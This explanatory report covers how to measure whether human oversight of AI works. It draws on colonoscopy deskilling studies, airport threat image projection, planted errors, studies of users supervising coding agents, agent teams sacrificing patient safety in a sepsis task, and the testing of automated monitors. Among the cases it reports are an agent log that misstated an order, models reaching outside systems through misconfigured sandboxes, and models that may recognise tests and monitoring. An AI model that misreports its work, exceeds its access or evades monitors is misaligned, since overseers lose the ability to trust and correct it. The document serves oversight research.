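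But the centres' workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients off their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Detection also fell most at the centres that had the highest rates at first, which would happen if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, found no other direct evidence of lost skill in clinicians exposed to AI.

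Even a real fall may not mean the doctors lost skill, because they were still using AI on other days and may have looked less carefully on the days without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 colonoscopies, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had the tool, 26.7 per cent while they used it, and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent.

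Neither group did significantly worse after using the tool than before, although a fall to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors is within the range of uncertainty. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may wear off after the AI is removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in detection during colonoscopies without AI, but the doctors' three additional years of experience could have masked a loss.

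In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation of the Polish results, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may scan the picture less closely because the AI does that, and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a polyp. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, which is a fair description of how much it can support.

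Van de Sande and colleagues advise hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. The Polish figures are a reason to begin that audit before AI is introduced. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent of patients with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. A hospital with only the later figures would see an apparent benefit from AI, but not that both rates were lower than before.

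### Fictional threats in real luggage

Many airports continuously measure how well the security officers who oversee bag screening spot threats. They use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. If the officer presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. The officer then examines the bag's image again without the inserted item, in case the bag contains a real threat. The system records every hit and miss, and the EU requires extra training for officers whose score falls below a threshold.

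In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at one European airport. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of finding the smuggled item.

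However, officers caught a smaller share of the smuggled items (79 per cent) than of the fictional ones, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that an officer would find 90 per cent of real threats. One reason may be that some projected images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers rated a sample of these images and, according to Buser and colleagues, found about a third unrealistic.

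The scores can be used to compare individuals only after many events. Buser and colleagues calculated their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 events per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. For decisions about one person, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the last half-year of the study, reaching 0.9 would have required 728 events per officer, more than any officer had. The required number had doubled in four years because average scores rose towards 100 per cent, which left smaller differences to measure. Scores may have risen because the officers became more skilled or because they started to recognise the images.

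Pooled scores can reveal problems with working conditions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after only ten minutes. But the scores can't show whether an officer is too suspicious. Buser and colleagues had no usable count of false alarms because officers also stop bags for oversized liquids and forgotten laptops.

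### Planting errors among live AI outputs

The EDPS suggests threat image projection, which inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images that airport officers check, as a way to keep the overseers of automated decisions alert. Inserting false AI outputs is riskier than inserting fictional guns, because someone can be hurt if the overseer misses a false output. For example, if software removed an AI tool's mark from a real bleed on a CT scan and the radiologist then missed the bleed, the patient would go untreated.

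A safer method is to mix in archived scans with known diagnoses and invented patient names, some paired with a wrong output. The software must intercept each planted case when the radiologist signs it, before the report reaches a ward or a patient's record, and then reveal any error, whether or not the radiologist caught it. If the software can't confirm that it has removed the case, it should hold the report and alert someone. It should also stop planting cases while urgent scans are waiting, because each one would delay a real patient's scan by four minutes. Some planted cases should carry correct outputs to provide the false alarm rate that the airport lacked.

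The network controller is harder to test this way because it acts without approval, so there is no approval step at which to intercept an error. The company could show a false reroute only on the engineer's screen and send the engineer's response to a simulator. But a real fault might begin during the exercise, so any real alarm would have to end the exercise at once. It may be simpler to plant errors in the log of past reroutes that engineers review each week.

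Feedback can also cause mistakes. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it held no fictional threat. A radiologist who doubts an output and learns that it was not a planted error might likewise conclude that it was right, so the software should not reveal whether an error was planted until the radiologist's decision is final.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In the eye-tracking experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people who saw known targets among the real cases looked more at items that shared features with the targets they saw most often, but they didn't inspect more of each display. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. A hospital should therefore plant unmarked bleeds as well as false marks.

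### Two hospitals with the same override rate

It is much easier to count how often overseers override the system, because the log already contains that figure. But the override rate alone can't show whether oversight works. If overseers never reject a correct output, then:

override rate = machine error rate × detection rate

An override rate of 2 per cent fits both of these invented hospitals.

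| Per 10,000 outputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 250 (2.5 per cent) | 1,000 (10 per cent) |
| Detection rate | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Overrides | 200 (2 per cent) | 200 (2 per cent) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 | 800 |
| Errors to expect among 500 accepted outputs | 2 or 3 | About 41 |

Hospital B lets through 16 times as many errors. A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 2 to 1 per cent, the vendor may have halved the tool's errors, or the overseers may have stopped checking. An audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That would be reassuring if the system were wrong only in the other 5 per cent, but alarming if it were wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

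The hospitals can find out which situation they are in by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of accepted outputs, without seeing the tool's output or the first radiologist's decision. At Hospital B, 41 errors in a sample of 500 imply about 800 among the 9,800 accepted outputs. Adding the 200 that overseers caught gives about 1,000 errors, so the detection rate is about 20 per cent. The estimate for Hospital A is less precise. If its sample contains three errors, the detection rate could be from about 54 to 94 per cent, and the hospital needs more samples before it can be confident that its oversight is working. Someone should also check the overrides, because needless ones raise the override rate without removing any errors.

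The second radiologist will miss some errors too, so the hospital should also check results against later scans and diagnoses where it has them. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups of people and include more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A hospital that does this has to weight the results, or the added difficult cases will make the tool look worse than it is.

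Overseers can also record their own judgment on some cases before they see the system's output, which the EDPS suggests as a way to detect automation bias. If they often change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it, the system is misleading them.

### Practising the stop and the manual work

These measures show whether people notice errors, but not whether they can still stop the system. The network company could pause the controller in one branch office on a quiet night, with fixed routes ready, and later in several offices at once. The engineer on call shouldn't know the time in advance. The company should compare the time the whole response takes with the time budget, and continue the drill until the controller is running normally again. A drill can uncover an expired password, or a new router that nobody connected to the stop function. If the company considers a live drill too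 dangerous, it doesn't have a safe state.

For manual work, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation. The Polish study suggests this may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it (648 of 1,382), but their detection rate fell. If the fall was real, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. Manual sessions should therefore include cases with known answers and prompt feedback, so that the hospital notices if performance drops.

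Patients may be worse off if the hospital withholds a useful tool. A radiologist can avoid this by recording a diagnosis before looking at the tool's marks. Engineers can use a simulator to practise handling double link failures, which may not occur on the real network for years.

### When to repeat the full test

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) leaves open whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a new assessment. A yearly test is easy to plan, but a model that changes a month after the test could then run for 11 months before anyone checks whether oversight still works. A company could combine a yearly test, which catches slow changes, with extra tests whenever the model changes or evidence of non-compliance appears.

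| Trigger | Why the old result no longer applies | What to do until the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Overseers know the old model's mistakes | Keep the old version, or have a person approve each action |
| New task, site or type of input | The test covered other conditions | Keep the system out of the new area |
| New staff or a higher workload | Other people took the test, or had more time | Pair new overseers with experienced ones, and keep the old workload |
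| Near miss | An error got past the overseer, and only luck or another safeguard prevented harm | Narrow the operating limits |

A company that updates its model every week can't repeat the full test each time. It can first run the old and new versions on the same archived cases, then repeat the full test if the new version makes different kinds of errors, even if it makes fewer. One new engineer may need only the individual test, but a team that has replaced a third of its members should repeat the team exercise. These thresholds are a matter of judgment, and the company should set them before deployment, when nobody is under pressure to explain away poor results.

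### Is constant testing surveillance?

Overseers have good reason to object to hidden tests, recorded scores and second readings of their work. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. People who fear for their jobs may reject more outputs to be safe, or keep quiet about near misses. The EDPS wants investigators to examine alerts, procedures and tools instead of blaming whoever was on duty.

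The objection is strongest when employers use the scores against individuals, because a score based on a small sample can be unfair. Suppose a radiologist who catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run reads 80 scans a day, with one planted error per 100 scans. The radiologist will see 20 planted errors in 25 working days, and has about a one-in-five chance of catching 14 or fewer. A hospital that retrained everyone who scored 70 per cent or less would therefore retrain many good overseers who had been unlucky.

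The objection is weaker against measurement itself. Without it, a hospital may not discover that its oversight has failed until a patient is injured, and the radiologist who signed the report may take the blame. Measurement can protect overseers by showing, for example, that detection drops after the sixth hour of a shift. For that purpose, the hospital can pool results by shift and workload, and show individual scores only to the person concerned. It should tell staff beforehand that some errors are planted. If someone's results stay poor, the hospital should carry out a separate, much longer assessment before imposing any consequences.

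These checks add to radiologists' workload. At four minutes a scan, reading 10,000 scans takes about 667 hours. Planting another 100 adds 1 per cent to that, rereading 500 accepted ones adds 5 per cent, and drills add more. If the hospital doesn't lower its daily targets to compensate, radiologists will have less time for each scan and will probably miss more errors.

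## Can people oversee AI agents that work for hours unattended?

People can't check every step of an AI agent that works for hours, but they can limit what it can do and test its results without relying on its own report. Such an agent works by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser. Suppose an engineer at the network company asks an agent at 6 pm to rewrite the program that copies link capacities from the routers into the controller's records, and then goes home. By morning the agent has taken 1,000 actions, changed 40 files and written half a page about what it did. All the tests pass, but none of them covers a router that doesn't answer. When that happens, the new program keeps the old capacity without marking it as out of date.

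A radiologist who doubts a flag on a CT scan can look at the scan, but the engineer would have to check 1,000 actions, which would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. Even if an agent averages one uncorrected mistake per 1,000 actions, and the mistakes are independent, only 37 per cent of such nights will be free of them.

A company may also have several agents working at once, and some faults arise between them, such as when one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs. The overseer often depends on a record the agent wrote. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a user who had an agent order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the user believed it, but the website showed only two.

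### How agents may wear out their overseers

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing today's agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They say someone has to judge an agent's actions while it works, because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions to test beforehand, and the finished result may not show what went wrong along the way. That person is usually the user, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to question each step. The agent asks for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. Users also lose skill and their grasp of the situation, as Bainbridge warned.

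They add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system did well. Tired overseers are quicker to approve confident plans that are easy to skim, so training an agent on their approvals may produce more such plans, which overseers may then check even less carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of preventing this. Applied to the overnight agent, their measures would be roughly as follows.

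| Who acts | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the user think first | The engineer writes down what the new program must do before seeing the agent's plan |
| Developer | Ask for fewer, larger decisions | The agent presents all related changes together, after automatic checks |
| Employer | Measure the quality of review | Someone looks into it if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same |
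| Employer | Protect attention and skill | Engineers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly write code without an agent |
| Employer | Separate the roles | The person who approves the program gains nothing from its early completion |

Much of this argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Researchers have measured automation bias and the decline in attention among people who monitor machines, but the evidence on lost skills is weaker. The colonoscopy studies conflict, and Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts of losing focus. They call the training loop "potential" and give no case of a developer observing it. They haven't tested their measures on people who oversee agents.

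Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent acts, whereas a search engine only returns results for the user to judge. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues' starting claim also goes too far, because an engineer can judge an agent's overnight work the next morning if the company can undo all of it.

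### Do experienced users check less, or check differently?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the largest set of data on how people supervise agents. It analyses the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's own commercial coding agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned these requests off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

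More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Fatigue is one of two explanations that fit these figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Someone in that state loses little by switching the requests off. People also use Claude Code for long enough to get tired, averaging 20 hours a week according to a later Anthropic report.

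The other explanation is justified reliance. Users may have learned what the agent does well, so they let it work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favours this reading and takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, people had less reason to intervene.

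However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of good oversight. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If that share was the same for all users, new users corrected the agent or gave it context in about 1.6 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9 per cent. Users who have switched off permission requests also have to interrupt to object, whereas a new user can refuse a request.

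Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, so human checks are less common on the work that is hardest to get right. Fatigue need not be the cause, because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many.

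On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Such questions are useful if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, but they wouldn't help with the silent router, which the agent never considered.

The data provide little evidence about agents that work all night. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only about one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes in January 2026. Long runs are probably more common now. The data also don't show how many mistakes the agents made or how many of those mistakes people noticed. Without those numbers, a high approval rate is as hard to interpret as the two hospitals' override rate.

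### How often do people notice an agent's mistakes?

Experiments can answer this because the researchers know where the mistakes are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the compulsory tests fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent.

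Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had not simply accepted the code.

| How far participants got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
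| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop-off was between running any check and running one that targeted the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when totaling a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

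Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that regular users naturally learn when to check.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

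Detection ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so the 39 per cent figure is not a general detection rate. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But engineers who use a good agent every day may do worse, because two-thirds of these tasks contained a defect and people tend to miss more defects when defects are rare (the prevalence effect).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a different kind of agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

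In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But many participants who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, even though an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make an error such as misreading a price.

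For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Participants as a whole judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

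Judging by the reported averages, this small gain came entirely from participants accepting more correct answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but were more confident when they did so with the new one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). One possible cause is that the new display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent's record described as met, even if that was false. Overseers may be worse off with a neat summary of an unreliable record than with an untidy one.

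### Which controls work while nobody is watching?

If people miss many mistakes when they review an agent's work, a company needs controls that depend less on the reviewers' attention. The main options have different weaknesses.

| Control | For the overnight agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible actions | It waits before it deletes old records or emails a customer | A reversible change can do lasting harm before anyone reverses it |
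| Plan agreed in advance | The engineer approves a list of steps at 6 pm | The plan can't cover what the agent discovers at 2 am |
| Restricted permissions | It can read from the routers but change only a copy of the program | It can still do bad work within its permissions |
| Checkpoints with rollback | It saves all the files after each stage | Someone has to notice that a rollback is necessary |
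| Automated monitor | Another program reads each action and alerts the engineer on call | It may miss errors or raise too many false alarms |

Asking only about irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, a night of 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests, few enough for an engineer to think about each one properly. The estimate comes from a model that classified each action in isolation, so it may miss harmless-looking steps that together can't be undone.

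Agreeing on a plan with an agent offers less protection than it seems to. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents could get a different price, and only two participants noticed. No plan is likely to list every such assumption. Users also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw partial results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which involving users in the planning didn't help them trust an agent appropriately. A plan is still useful for catching a misunderstanding before the agent spends a night acting on it.

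Permissions protect the company even when nobody is watching the agent. Anthropic describes a sandbox, an isolated area for an agent to work in, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The configuration also needs testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems and attributes them to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

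For the overnight job, it is probably best to let the agent work freely on a copy, save its progress at checkpoints and have an engineer decide in the morning whether the program goes live. The time budget then starts at the release, so nobody has to watch at night. But Dissanayake's participants failed at this same review task most of the time. The engineer should therefore write some of the tests before the agent starts, without its help, and include conditions such as a router that doesn't respond. After the release, the program should run on a few unimportant links first.

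### Can agents check one another?

A company could also ask other agents to review the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found it didn't reliably help. The researchers compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiments with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

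In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to detect at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to detect at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to sacrifice.

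Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent or of the same team on another task.

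Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, discover that it missed patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained the gap in the news task much less clearly. Gaube and colleagues saw the same risk with two human overseers in hiring.

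| Change to the team | Result in the two programming tasks |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, or separate reviewers or the manager review it | Unreliable, even with instructions to look for safety problems |
| Shared group chat | Some improvement on the sepsis task with two models, but unreliable overall |
| One agent is responsible for the safety of the whole program and may change any file | Often effective, but uneven between models |
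| The manager writes a safety specification before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| Safety lead and specification together | The most reliable, close to or above the single agent in nearly all cases |

The combination worked less well for one model on the news task, where it left a gap of 8 points. In a further experiment with consulting proposals, giving one agent authority over ethics raised a team's ethics score above that of a single agent, at least with the oldest model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and no person oversaw the teams. They used a single agent's behaviour as the benchmark, and that behaviour can also be wrong. Their results support naming a safety lead among the agents, but they don't show that such an agent can replace a human overseer.

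The review probably failed because each reviewer looked at one part of the program, while the danger lay in the program as a whole. An engineer who sets up a team of agents should therefore have one of them run the finished program on realistic data, and should personally look at the result.

### Who tests the monitors?

An automated monitor can read every action an agent takes, which no person could do, and pass the suspicious ones to an overseer. Like the network controller's alarm, it needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, checking those 1,000 alerts at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day.

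A monitor also can't find problems in records it never receives. After the cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic used an agent to help search about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident.

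Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for a Claude model to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the scan catches serious incidents. Even if the four were independent test cases, finding all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 per cent. They weren't independent, because all four involved tests by the same outside partner.

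Companies can test monitors with planted cases, as they test people, but the cases should come from someone who didn't build the monitor. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may understand their tests and monitoring better than researchers believe, so good test results may overstate how well the monitor works in normal use.

Developers currently do much of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, how it evaluated that monitoring and what limitations remain. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions, known as misalignment, was low.

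METR reviewed that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

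Agents' limited capabilities are only a temporary protection for anyone who plans to rely on monitors. If agents become more capable and the monitoring stays the same, the reason for accepting the risk no longer holds.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report and so didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR states that its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review of the text. METR expects different terms for future work. An outside evaluator could learn much more by planting its own test cases in a company's live monitoring, and could then publish how many the monitors caught.
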